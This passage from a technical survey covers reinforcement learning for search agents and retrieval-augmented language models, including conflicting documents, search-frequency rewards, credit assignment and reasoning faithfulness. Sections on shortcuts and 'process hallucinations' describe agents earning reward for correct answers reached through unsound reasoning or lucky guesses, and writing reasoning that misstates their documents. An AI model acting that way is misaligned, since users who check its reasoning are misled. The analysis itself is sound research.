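| Correct, single-hop | 31.7% | 74.4% | 74.7% | 80.0% | 80.9% |
| Correct, multi-hop | 27.7% | 65.7% | 72.0% | 77.6% | 75.1% |
| Wrong, single-hop | 32.3% | 11.3% | 22.0% | 26.0% | 29.4% |
| Wrong, multi-hop | 25.9% | 13.5% | 24.9% | 26.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong, several conflicts | 25.8% | 8.1% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 37.3% |
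| Self-contradictory | 29.7% | 59.5% | 68.5% | 75.3% | 76.3% |
| Irrelevant | 64.5% | 62.2% | 66.6% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| Partly relevant, HotpotQA | 20.9% | 20.4% | 30.1% | 27.9% | 31.5% |
| Partly relevant, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 25.5% | 22.5% | 32.2% | 34.0% | 37.5% |
| Partly relevant, MuSiQue | 4.4% | 6.4% | 11.8% | 11.8% | 12.0% |

The largest gains over GRPO, about 17 points, are on the two harder sets with wrong documents. On single-hop questions with wrong documents, the gain is only 3.4 points, and the trained model still does slightly worse than the untrained model without documents. Two methods that need no training, Astute RAG and CK-PLUG, do no better with wrong documents than simply giving the model the documents.

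Ordinary GRPO raised accuracy on multi-hop questions with wrong documents from 13.5% for the untrained model to 26.9%. Some answers during training must therefore have been correct and earned a reward, which is plausible because half of the ConFiQA training passages were wrong and the untrained model sometimes answered correctly despite them.

The method can be less accurate than GRPO when the documents are correct. On multi-hop questions, it scored 2.5 points lower, and 4.3 points lower with Llama 3.1 8B. With Llama, it also scored below GRPO on MuSiQue and on self-contradictory documents (73.7% against 76.6%). With the larger Qwen2.5-14B, its lead over GRPO on wrong documents shrank to 8.9 points on multi-hop questions, 1.6 on single-hop questions and 1.3 on questions with several conflicts.

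The loss of accuracy with correct documents depends partly on the weight given to the document branch. On the questions with several conflicts, doubling that weight raised accuracy with correct documents from 75.5% to 78.0%, slightly above GRPO's 77.4%. Accuracy with wrong documents fell from 37.3% to 32.7%, still well above GRPO's 19.7%.

### What produces the gain

The joint pool accounts for less of the improvement than the worked example suggests. On the questions with several conflicts, accuracy averaged over correct and wrong documents was 48.6% for GRPO and 56.4% for Knowledgeable-R1. Using all three branches but keeping the full penalty on failed parametric answers gave 48.1%, while fixing the penalty factor at 0.01 throughout training gave 56.0%. Adding parametric answers to the comparison therefore didn't raise this average until the penalty on failed ones was sharply reduced. Adjusting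 the penalty during training added only 0.4 points over the fixed factor of 0.01 here, but on single-hop questions it added 2 points over the best fixed value.

A likely reason is that wrong parametric answers outnumber right ones, since the untrained model answered only about a quarter of these questions correctly without documents. With full penalties, training mostly makes parametric answers less likely, and some of that effect probably carries over to questions the model had answered correctly.

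The other parts matter most when the model knows the answer and the documents are wrong. On these questions, the full method scored 79.6%. Removing the document branch's global advantage lowered the score to 66.9%, and removing the question-only objective lowered it to 75.8%. GRPO scored 46.5%.

Knowledgeable-R1's lead over GRPO also depends heavily on the share of wrong documents in the training data. When half of the training questions came with wrong documents, it beat GRPO by 17.0 points on multi-hop questions with wrong documents. The lead fell to 9.3 points when the share was a quarter, and to 3.0 points (17.3% against 14.3%) when it was only 1%. The developers take the result at 1% as evidence that the model learns to recognize unreliable documents, not just how common they are. The result does show that a few examples help, but a real search system with mostly good results would supply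 few of the cases the method needs, which is also a problem for RPO's filter.

### Better recall as another explanation

Reinforcement learning could also raise these scores simply by improving the model's recall of facts. The model would then have more correct parametric answers to fall back on, even if it were no better at judging documents.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* that reinforcement learning improves recall. They took PopQA questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong in three separate runs and counted how often each question's subject and answer occur together in a large collection of text. They trained the model only on pairs that never occur together, which it had probably never seen, and tested it on pairs that often do, which it had probably seen but could not recall. The two sets also covered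 different relations, so the model could not learn the test answers from the training questions.

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test questions from 0% to 10.1%, while supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions raised it to only 1.0%. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, accuracy was 7.1% with reinforcement learning and 0.6% with supervised fine-tuning. The method uses word counts to estimate roughly what a model has seen, but this weakness applies equally to both kinds of training.

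Most of the gain came from training on fresh attempts. The 8B model scored 9.6%, close to the result for GRPO, when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on new correct answers collected for each batch from the model as it trained, compared with 2.4% when they used correct answers it wrote before training began. Repeated attempts seem to teach the model ways to reach facts it already stores, such as first recalling related people or places.

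Knowledgeable-R1 also tested the trained Qwen2.5-7B models without documents, on the same multi-hop questions that came with wrong documents. These results make it possible to estimate how much improved recall contributes.

| Model | No documents | Wrong documents |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.9% | 13.5% |
| GRPO | 31.5% | 26.9% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 36.7% | 43.9% |

GRPO and Knowledgeable-R1 both improved recall, and Knowledgeable-R1, which includes training on answering without documents, improved it more. It leads GRPO by 5.2 points without documents and by 17.0 points with wrong ones. Better recall could therefore explain roughly a third of the lead with wrong documents, and the rest probably comes from how the two models use the documents.

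In the last row, the trained model also scored 7 points higher with bad documents than without them, so it does more than ignore them. A passage with one invented fact may still contain true statements that help with another hop. For example, Tolkien's biography could help if it mentioned that Peter Jackson filmed his novel.

### How many successes training needs

Knowledgeable-R1 supplies successful parametric answers that the model would seldom produce with documents in its input. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how often a rare action must succeed before reinforcement learning picks it up. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, they used an artificial world where they controlled what the model had learned beforehand.

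The world is a text game in which obstacles block the exit from a room. A key normally opens a locked chest, but it jams 20% of the time. In a small share $\nu$ of cases the lock has changed, so the key never works and another tool, such as a hammer, does. Both kinds of failure look the same. After $k$ failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

$$P(\text{changed} \mid k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1 - \nu)\,0.2^k}$$

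With $\nu = 0.05$, this probability rises from 5% to 21% after one failure and 57% after two. With one try left, the hammer is the better choice once the probability exceeds about 44%, so the best player switches after two failures.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on nine million games by a player who switched with this probability. After two failures, the models chose the hammer 56% of the time. GRPO, with a reward for leaving the room in time, raised that to 77%. After one failure, when switching is premature, GRPO lowered the rate from 22% to 10%. The reward therefore moved the models towards the better choice in both cases, rather than simply strengthening the familiar action.

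The result changed when early switches were rare in the training games. The researchers ran GRPO 210 times, varying how rare the switch was, on nine rules like the one linking the key to the chest. The model learned to switch on none of the rules in 138 runs, on all nine in 53, and on some of them in only 19. When the switch appeared in at most 1 in 232 decisions, the model did not learn it in any of 90 runs, and training made the switch even rarer.

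One number, which the researchers could calculate before training, predicted which runs would succeed. It is the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins:

$$D = \sum_i r\left(1 - (1 - q_i)^N\right)$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability that one attempt at problem $i$ switches and wins, $N$ is the number of attempts in a group, and $r$ is the number of times the model sees each problem. A run's chance of learning to switch was about 10% with 10 successful groups, 50% with about 35, and about 90% with 80.

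A group with five successful attempts adds no more to the count than a group with one, which is why many small groups work better than a few large ones. With 102,400 attempts in total, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch with groups of four, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. Showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of successful runs from 1 of 10 to 10 of 10. Some switches that had seemed too rare to learn needed only more training. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs succeeded, almost exactly as predicted.

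These models had between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters, and the conflict was between a habit and the model's own failed actions. No one has tested the count on a large pretrained model that reads retrieved documents, so applying it to RAG is an inference. The threshold also changed with the training settings. With a lower learning rate, for example, a run needed two to three times as many successful groups.

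The formula still helps explain why re-scored answers could matter. Suppose a model shown wrong documents gives its correct parametric answer in 0.1% of attempts. With 1,000 such questions and a group of 16 attempts for each, only about 16 groups would contain a correct answer. If the same model is right in a quarter of its attempts without documents, about 990 of the 1,000 groups would contain a correct answer to re-score.

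### Rewarding searches only when needed

A search agent has to choose between its memory and the documents several times per question. For the Fellowship question, it might recall that Peter Jackson directed the film and search only for his birthplace.

Agents rewarded only for the final answer tend to learn to search every time. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 on seven question sets. The model searched on every question, although it could have answered 27.6% of them from memory. Once an agent always searches, it never tries to answer from memory alone, so its attempts can't be used to tell when memory would have been enough.

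The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes several methods that reward agents for relying on memory when they can. One comes from *R1-Searcher++* (2025), in which Song, Jiang and colleagues built an agent of the same name from Qwen2.5-7B. Each correct answer earns 1. The correct attempts with the fewest searches also earn a bonus of twice the variance in the number of searches, up to a cap. If four correct attempts used 0, 1, 1 and 2 searches, the variance is 0.5, so the attempt without a search could earn 2 and the others would earn 1. If all four had searched once, none would earn a bonus.

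The bonus works only if attempts differ, so training starts with supervised fine-tuning on 805 examples that mix recalled and retrieved information. R1-Searcher++ is also meant to store retrieved facts in the agent's weights. A separate model rewrites successful attempts as reasoning without searches, and the agent trains on the rewritten versions whose final answer is correct. Song and colleagues assume that the retrieved information is entirely correct. The agent could therefore memorize an error from a false document whenever the final answer happened to be right.

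On four multi-hop question sets, R1-Searcher++ made 1.61 searches per question, compared with 2.30 for its predecessor R1-Searcher and 3.42 for Search-R1. A language model judged 55.2% of R1-Searcher++'s answers correct, compared with 52.9% of R1-Searcher's and 48.6% of Search-R1's. But its F1 score was slightly lower than R1-Searcher's, at 53.7 against 54.5. Removing the bonus raised the number of searches only from 1.74 to 1.91 on one set and from 2.06 to 2.37 on another.

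IKEA, another method from 2025, also rewards some wrong attempts. A correct answer earns 1.6 without a search and 0.2 less for each search, up to three. A wrong answer earns 0.05 if the agent searched and nothing if it did not, which encourages searching when memory fails. Half of the training questions are ones the model can answer from memory, because training only on those would teach it never to search and training only on harder ones would teach it always to search. With a 3-billion-parameter model, removing both search-related rewards barely changed exact match (from 48.4% to 48.6%) but raised the average number of searches from 1.07 to 1.86.

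Lin and colleagues argue that rewards based on counting searches can teach an agent to avoid searching instead of teaching it to recognize what it knows. Their method, AdaSearch, trains the model to answer questions and to choose a source in separate stages. It first uses GRPO on two groups of attempts at each question, one from memory and one with search. Keeping the groups separate prevents successful searches from crowding out practice at recall. This doesn't teach the model which source to choose, so a later stage does. The model answers each training question several times from memory, and the question counts as answerable if at least half of the answers are right. The model then reasons in writing and predicts whether the question is answerable, and GRPO rewards correct predictions.

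The table shows averages over seven question sets for Qwen2.5-3B. The simple penalty takes 0.05 off a correct answer's reward for each search.

| Method | Exact match | Memory was right when the agent skipped the search | Share of unneeded searches skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | almost never skipped | 0.0% |
| Simple penalty | 33.2% | 36.1% | 76.8% |
| IKEA | 35.3% | 45.0% | 53.4% |
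| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 45.1% | 68.8% |

AdaSearch made the best decisions overall and used 34% to 38% fewer searches than Search-R1. But when it answered from memory, it was wrong more often than right, though with Llama 3.2 3B it was right 53.0% of the time. Every method that skipped searches was less accurate than always searching. IKEA had beaten Search-R1 in a different test, but a model could answer half of that test's questions from memory. Whether selective searching improves accuracy or only saves time therefore depends on how much the model already knows about the questions.

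More recent methods adjust the reward to the question. *SAAS* (2026) describes a method that penalizes every search on questions that need none. On questions that do need searching, it penalizes only the searches beyond the fewest that any correct attempt used. If that minimum is two, the penalty starts with the third search. It applies no penalty when it is unclear whether a question needs a search. The search penalty applies only to fully correct answers, so an agent cannot gain by giving a quick wrong one.

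When neither memory nor search gives a reliable answer, the best response may be "I don't know", but rewarding only correct answers discourages it. *BAPO* (2026) reports that GRPO training on 5,000 multi-hop questions sharply reduced how often Qwen2.5-3B gave this response, and that adding a reward for it created a trade-off with accuracy. *KbSD* (2026) describes a scheme whose target behaviour is to combine memory and retrieved documents when both are reliable, rely on the reliable one when only one is, and refuse when neither is.

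A bonus for fewer searches can also favour a lucky guess. When asked for the birthplace of a film's director, an agent that answers "New Zealand" because it remembers where the film was shot would earn 1.6 under IKEA's reward, while one that looks up the director and then his birthplace would earn 1.2. *SOAR* (2026) describes an agent that lists what it remembers separately from what it found for each search and, before answering, states which of the two it relied on.

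## What a final-answer reward cannot tell apart

A reward based on exact match cannot distinguish a lucky guess of "New Zealand" from a careful search that ends in the same answer. The argument that such a reward teaches little about individual steps has three premises:

1. The reward depends only on the final answer.
2. Trajectories with sound steps and trajectories with unsound steps can end in the same answer, and trajectories that share a sound step can end in different answers.
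3. Group-based methods such as GRPO give every token that the model wrote in a trajectory the same advantage.

A single update based on a final-answer reward cannot separate the good steps in a trajectory from the bad ones. *TREEPS-RAG* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such training as treating all the search and reasoning decisions in a trajectory as equally responsible for its outcome, although only some of them determined it.

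The first premise is true by definition, and earlier sections gave several examples of the second. The third depends on the training method, so researchers can change it while keeping the same reward.

### Four attempts at one question

Suppose a search agent makes four attempts at the Fellowship question. Two are right and two are wrong, so the mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5.

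| Attempt | First step | Second step | Answer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Finds that Peter Jackson directed the film | Finds his birthplace | New Zealand | +1 |
| B | Reads a page about the filming locations | None | New Zealand | +1 |
| C | Finds that Peter Jackson directed the film | Reads about an Australian with the same name | Australia | −1 |
| D | Wrongly names Steven Spielberg as the director | Finds Spielberg's birthplace | United States | −1 |

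Training makes B's search for filming locations more likely, although that search finds nothing about the director. It also makes C's search for the director less likely, although that search was right. A began with the same search as C, and training on A makes it more likely. If A and C worded the search identically and were equally long, the two effects cancel out, and the four attempts together make the agent no more likely to look up the director.

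Length can make this worse. Search-R1's version of GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by the number of tokens the model wrote in it. If B is half as long as A because it skipped a search, each of B's tokens gets twice the weight of each of A's.

### Missing errors and misplaced blame

B and C illustrate different problems. B's reward is misleading because B's reasoning was unsound. C's reward accurately reflects a wrong answer but doesn't show which step caused the failure.

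In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) compared two ways of training a reward model to pick the best of many solutions that a language model had written to a mathematics problem. One large reward model learned from about 800,000 labels that people gave to individual steps in 75,000 solutions. Another was trained on final answers. The team tested both on 234 recent questions from science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each question. The model trained on steps chose a solution with the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers. Taking the most common answer was right 61.3% of the time.

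The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team also ran a controlled comparison. They trained smaller reward models on one set of solutions with three kinds of label:

- The final-answer label came from an automatic check of whether the answer was right.
- The whole-solution label recorded whether the large reward model judged the whole solution sound.
- The step labels recorded the large model's verdict on each step, up to the first mistake.

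Whole-solution labels worked noticeably better than final-answer labels. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to solutions that, like attempt B, reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. Step labels worked better still. They add nothing to the whole-solution label when a solution is sound, but otherwise they show where the first mistake is, the information missing for attempt C.

This is good evidence that both problems affect reward models, but weaker evidence about training a search agent, because Lightman and colleagues never used reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions. They cite an earlier comparison on primary-school mathematics that found similar final accuracy with step labels and final-answer labels.

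### Fewer successes on longer questions

A final-answer reward also becomes rarer as questions require more hops. Suppose an agent gets each hop right 60% of the time, independently, and must get every hop right to answer correctly. The table shows how often it succeeds, and how often a group of attempts contains at least one success. Search-R1 used groups of five with GRPO.

| Hops | One attempt succeeds | At least one success in five | At least one success in eight | Failed attempts with a correct first hop |
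|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 89% | 97% | 38% |
| 3 | 22% | 70% | 86% | 49% |
| 4 | 13% | 50% | 67% | 54% |

With four hops, half of the groups of five contain no success, so the agent learns nothing from them. That leaves fewer successful groups, and the number of successful groups predicted whether training worked in the previous section's key-and-hammer experiments.

The last column shows how much correct work the reward penalizes. More than half of the failed four-hop attempts got the first hop right. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failed attempt gets −0.38, whether it went wrong at the first hop or the last.

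### Choosing between whole answers has the same limit

The methods in earlier sections that choose between a parametric and a retrieved answer also evaluate each answer as a whole. Suppose a model has learned that Peter Jackson directed the film but also, wrongly, that he was born in Australia, so its parametric answer is "Australia". The search returns Tolkien's biography and an extract from Jackson's that gives his birthplace but doesn't mention the film. Given these documents, the model wrongly identifies Tolkien as the director and answers "South Africa".

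The model's own answer and the retrieved one are both wrong, so even the oracle chooser fails, and RPO has no preference pair to train on. But the model had the information for both hops, the first in its memory and the second in the documents.

A simple calculation shows how much whole-answer choice can lose. Suppose each source gets each hop right with probability $p$, independently, over $k$ hops. A perfect chooser between whole answers succeeds with probability

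$$1 - (1 - p^k)^2$$

while a perfect chooser that picks the better source at every hop succeeds with probability

$$\big(1 - (1 - p)^2\big)^k$$

With $p = 0.6$, the figures are 59% and 71% for two hops, and 24% and 50% for four. The real difference is probably smaller, because a model that reads documents can also draw on its memory, and the two sources often fail on the same facts. A search agent can also switch sources between hops, but a final-answer reward doesn't indicate which source to trust at each hop.

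### What averaging corrects

The four-attempt example describes one update, and training makes thousands. A step that helps will appear in successful attempts more often than in failed ones, so its advantages will be positive on average. For large groups, the average advantage of a step is proportional to

$$P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{step}) - P(\text{right answer})$$

where both probabilities are for the model's current behaviour. Suppose the agent starts half of its attempts by searching for the director, which leads to a right answer 70% of the time, and half by searching for filming locations, which does so 50% of the time. The overall success rate is 60%, so the difference is +0.1 for the director search and −0.1 for the other. Attempts like C still penalize the director search, but successful ones more than make up for it.

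This is a strong objection to the claim that final-answer rewards cannot teach good steps at all, though learning them this way takes more data. In this example, about 46 attempts of each kind are needed for the difference in success rates to be twice its standard error. One group provides far fewer, but a model can learn the same lesson from many questions, and Search-R1's main training runs used batches of 512 for 500 updates.

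Averaging does not help if the unsound step succeeds more often than the sound ones. An agent that gets each hop right 60% of the time completes two hops only 36% of the time. If more than 36% of the directors in the training questions were born where their films were shot, looking up filming locations would earn a higher average reward than completing both hops. With four hops, a shortcut would only need to work more than 13% of the time. Trivedi and colleagues used the same comparison to explain why models take shortcuts on multi-hop questions.

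In *ProRAG*, Wang, Zhao and Dou (2026) make the same point about values averaged over many continuations of a step. A step can get a high value because it tends to lead to the right answer, even if it contains a logical error or an unsupported assumption. They use the term "process hallucinations" for right answers reached through flawed reasoning or unnecessary searches.

If new questions resemble the training questions, the shortcut may not reduce accuracy. It fails when the pattern breaks, as with *Lawrence of Arabia*, which was shot partly in Jordan but whose director, David Lean, was born in England. The shortcut would also mislead a user who checks the agent's reasoning before trusting an answer.

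### What a value function corrects

Changes in the final reward predicted by PPO's value function can also show which step helped. *AutoPSV* (2024) supports this idea with a proof that a scorer ideally trained on only final-answer labels estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer. The method uses changes in that score to label individual steps.

How much this helps depends on how PPO uses the predictions. A setting called $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how far each advantage relies on the final reward instead of the next prediction. If all the reward comes at the end and later rewards are not discounted, the advantages at the two extremes are

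$$A_t = r - V(s_t) \quad (\lambda = 1), \qquad A_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \quad (\lambda = 0)$$

where $r$ is the final reward, $V(s_t)$ is the predicted reward before the step, and $V(s_{t+1})$ is the prediction after it. For the last step, $r$ takes the place of $V(s_{t+1})$.

Suppose the value function predicts 0.5 at the start, 0.7 once the agent knows the director, and 0.9 once it has read the page about filming locations, where "New Zealand" appears repeatedly. Treating each search as one step, the advantages are:

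| First step | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| C's search for the director | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| B's search for filming locations | +0.5 | +0.4 |

At $\lambda = 0$ the value function corrects the blame on C, whose first step now gets credit. It doesn't correct the credit given to B, because a value function that predicts final answers accurately should assign a high value to a good shortcut. Its predictions are imperfect, especially early in training, so relying on them fully can introduce new errors.

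Search-R1 uses $\lambda = 1$, so its value function only provides a baseline for the final reward. A good first step in a failed attempt still gets a negative advantage.

### What Search-R1 learned from final answers

Despite these problems, Search-R1 works. Jin and colleagues trained it on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with exact match as the only reward. The agent could take up to four actions per question, and each search returned three Wikipedia passages. It received no examples of good searches and no reward for following the required format.

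The table shows exact match for Qwen2.5-7B. The average covers seven question sets, five of which played no part in training.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, no training | 29.9% | 23.5% | 5.8% | 30.4% |
| Prompted to alternate reasoning and searching | 13.3% | 14.9% | 7.2% | 23.9% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 24.2% | 27.3% | 8.3% | 27.6% |
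| Search-R1 with PPO | 43.3% | 38.2% | 19.6% | 43.1% |

Search alone and reinforcement learning alone did much worse than the combination. Prompting the model to search repeatedly also did worse than a single search, so the agent must have learned to search better, not just more often. The Search-R1 results in the table are for a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Starting from the instruction-tuned version gave a lower average of 38.5%. *ReSearch* (2025) describes another agent trained with GRPO and without examples of reasoning steps.

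In the first 100 updates, the agent's responses became much shorter as it dropped filler words, and the reward rose only slightly. After that, the agent searched more often and the reward rose substantially.

Model size made a large difference on the hardest questions. On MuSiQue, the 3-billion-parameter base model scored 4.9% after training, compared with 4.7% for a single search without training. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 24.1%, compared with 5.1% for the untrained single search. This fits the calculation above, since a weak model rarely completes a chain and so rarely earns a reward. But size could matter for other reasons. Also, the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.3%, more than twice as much as the base model of the same size.

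One of Jin and colleagues' examples asks for the city and state where the singer behind the fragrance Curious was born. The agent searched for the fragrance, learned that it was Britney Spears's, and then found that she was born in McComb, Mississippi. It already had the full answer, but it made a third search for the location of McComb. Jin and colleagues interpret this as the agent checking its own work. GRPO would give the third search the same advantage as the two that found the answer, whether it was a useful check or a waste of time.

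The number of passages per search also affected training, with average exact match at 37.5% for one passage, 43.1% for three and 40.0% for five. Jin and colleagues suggest that irrelevant passages may teach the agent to rely less on what it retrieves. This would be a credit assignment error, because the agent would discount good passages on account of a few bad ones.

The comparison between PPO and GRPO does not show a clear benefit from PPO's value function. PPO averaged 43.1% with the 7-billion-parameter base model, against 35.0% for GRPO, but GRPO scored about 1 point higher in the other three comparisons, which used 3- and 7-billion-parameter models. GRPO learned faster, but its reward sometimes collapsed in long runs.

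Smaller groups did better with that same base model. Average exact match was 35.0% with groups of five, 36.3% with groups of three, and 41.0% with a single attempt per question. With one attempt there is no group to compare against, so the method becomes REINFORCE, an older algorithm that multiplies each attempt's update by its reward. A wrong answer earns 0, so the reward doesn't push the agent away from the good first step in an attempt like C. Training still reinforces the bad steps in attempts like B. Jin and colleagues attribute the better result to more stable training, but their experiment can't show whether the treatment of failed attempts also contributed.

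Search-R1 therefore disproves the strongest version of the argument, that final-answer rewards cannot teach a model to search over several steps. It doesn't show that the steps behind its correct answers are sound, because both training and testing used exact match, which grades only the final answer. The next section covers direct measurements of its faithfulness.

### When theory says final answers are enough

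Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that final-answer supervision can be almost as informative as step supervision. The learner starts with a set of trajectories, each labelled only with its total reward. It finds the step rewards whose sums best match those totals, labels the steps with them, and then uses any training method designed for step rewards.

For a model $\pi$ that the learner wants to evaluate, the error in its estimated average reward is at most a constant times

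$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\mathrm{old}}(s,a)}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of trajectories and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions the learner considers. The coverage ratio $C$ compares how often $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ with how often the model that produced the data did so. The error shrinks as $n$ grows, and it grows only polynomially with the number of steps.

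Step rewards can be recovered from totals, but the proof relies on many trajectories passing through the same states. With only attempt A, a learner could give the search for the director 0.3 too much and the search for his birthplace 0.3 too little, and the total would still be right. If other trajectories reach the same point and continue differently, their totals will reveal the mistake.

The result has four main conditions, which search agents meet only in part:

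| Condition | Search agents |
|---|---|
| The trajectories come from a fixed stock | Met when training on stored attempts, but not by Search-R1, which keeps making new ones |
| The total is a sum of step rewards | Met, but only by putting the whole reward on the last step |
| The true reward function is among those the learner considers | Plausible for a large network, but hard to check |
| The old trajectories cover the states and actions the new model will use | Hard to meet, because each state contains the whole history |

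The coverage condition is hard to satisfy because a search agent chooses each step after reading everything that came before. Two trajectories that differ by one word are in different states and may never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for language models that choose one token at a time, where covering every state amounts to covering every whole trajectory. The ratio $C$ can then grow exponentially with the length of the trajectory. If a new model makes each of 300 tokens 5% more probable than the old model did, the ratio for that trajectory is $1.05^{300}$, or more than 2 million.

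The theorem requires the total reward to be a sum of step rewards. A final-answer reward meets this condition if every step earns 0 except the last, which earns 1 for a right answer. But these step rewards don't depend on whether the agent identified the right director. The theorem is about finding a model with a high total reward, and attempts A and B have the same total, so it doesn't guarantee that the model's reasoning is sound.

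Alternatively, each hop can earn 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The final answer is right only if every hop is, so the outcome is the product of the hop rewards instead of their sum. The product makes learning harder because, with two hops, correcting the first changes the outcome only when the second is also right, whereas it would always raise a sum by 1.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how many trajectories are needed in both cases. When the total is the sum of the step rewards, giving only the total multiplies the number of trajectories needed by about $H$, the number of steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A four-step task would need roughly four times as many.

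With products, the number of trajectories needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Ren and Xie construct problems that resemble a combination lock, in which only one sequence of choices succeeds. Their bound implies that, for $H$ steps, a learner needs at least $2^{H-2}$ trajectories to get its expected success rate within 1/8 of the best possible. That is 4 trajectories for four steps and 262,144 for 20. If each hop is one step, two- to four-hop questions are too short for this growth to matter, but it could affect long research tasks. The bound describes the worst case, and real questions are usually less like a lock because similar searches work for many of them.

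*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for agents that keep making new attempts. It needs only about $H$ times as many trajectories as a comparable method with step rewards, provided that a single distribution of states and actions can cover everything the candidate models might do and that the learner's functions can represent the true rewards and values. But final answers may not be enough even when there are few hops. The paper also constructs two-step problems in which the number of attempts needed to learn from final outcomes grows exponentially with the complexity of the reward function, while learning from step rewards stays manageable.

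These positive results are for algorithms quite different from GRPO. Chen and colleagues' main method fits the reward and value functions jointly, which requires an optimization they call computationally inefficient. The proofs show that final outcomes can contain enough information to find a good model, but they don't show that current training methods extract it. Jia and colleagues therefore suggest that any practical advantage of step supervision probably comes from limitations of the algorithms.

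The TREEPS-RAG experiments fit that explanation. Zhang and colleagues kept Search-R1's exact-match reward but estimated a separate advantage for each step from the results of several continuations. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their method averaged 49.0% exact match over the same seven question sets, compared with 39.6% for Search-R1 trained with GRPO. They took the Search-R1 figure from Jin and colleagues' paper, so other differences in training could explain some of the gap. But their method also did better with newer Qwen3 models, when both methods had the same data and the same limit on attempts.

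## Rewards for reasoning that follows the evidence

Exact match checks whether Search-R1's final answer is right, but judging how the model reached it requires reading its reasoning. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), Xu, Wu and colleagues measured how well a search agent's reasoning fits the documents it retrieves and turned those measurements into rewards.

### Three links in a trajectory

Xu and colleagues call each stretch of reasoning that a search agent writes a thought, and they check three links:

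- **Thought to query:** the query should look for something the preceding thought says is missing.
- **Information to thought:** the thought after a search should make proper use of the documents that came back.
- **Thought to answer:** the last thought should support the final answer.

An agent working on the Fellowship question breaks the first link if it writes that it needs the director's name and then searches for filming locations. It breaks the second if it receives a page naming Peter Jackson as the director and writes that the page mentions no director. It breaks the third if it concludes that Jackson was born in New Zealand and answers "Australia".

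Xu and colleagues scored the thought-to-query link with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge and, separately, with a smaller model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. For Search-R1, the two scorers agreed on 95% of cases from Natural Questions and 83% of those from HotpotQA. Most of this agreement could be due to chance, because both scorers passed most of the queries. The reported kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.06 for Natural Questions and 0.13 for HotpotQA.

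Claude also judged the information-to-thought link, with a yes or no for each thought. A smaller judge trained to imitate Claude agreed with it on 85% of the HotpotQA cases, with a kappa of 0.67.

For the thought-to-answer link, a program checks whether the answer's words appear in the last thought. The text-comparison model gave this link much lower scores than the word check did (0.461 against 0.774 for Search-R1 on HotpotQA). Xu and colleagues read some of the disagreements and found that the model often rejected sound pairs because the answers were only a few words long. They therefore kept the word check, though it can miss paraphrases and can pass a thought that mentions the answer only to reject it.

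### What agents trained on final answers write

The table shows the results on HotpotQA for four 7-billion-parameter agents.

| Agent | Exact match | Thought to query | Information to thought | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 0.817 | 0.564 | 0.774 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 43.6% | 0.827 | 0.236 | 0.122 |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 0.808 | 0.586 | 0.912 |
| DeSA | 42.4% | 0.256 | 0.160 | 0.485 |

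The main difference between the first two agents is that the second also earned a reward for following the required output format. Their accuracy is almost the same, but their scores on the information-to-thought link are far apart. The gap is just as wide on Natural Questions, where the first agent scored 0.685 on the link with 48.0% exact match, and the second scored 0.241 with 48.8%.

The reason for the difference is visible in the transcripts. After receiving documents, the agent with the format reward often went straight to planning its next search without discussing what it had read. It also tended to keep searching until it ran out of turns, and then had to answer after a thought that only described what it was looking for.

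Accuracy is therefore of little use for judging whether an agent's written reasoning uses its documents. But a low score doesn't prove that the agent made a wrong step, because it could have used a passage to choose a sensible query without writing about it. The version of Search-R1 that wrote less was just as accurate, so it probably did use its documents.

Some failures are clearly errors. When asked for the title of Louisa Goldman's husband, Search-R1 retrieved a passage that mentioned a banker born "to Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman". It then wrote that there was no information about her husband.

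A high score is also weak evidence of good reasoning. Xu and colleagues define the information-to-thought link as a valid summary of the documents or a valid deduction from them, but in their prompt they tell the judge to check only whether the thought "considers" the documents. A thought that wrongly concludes from Tolkien's biography that the director was born in South Africa would probably pass.

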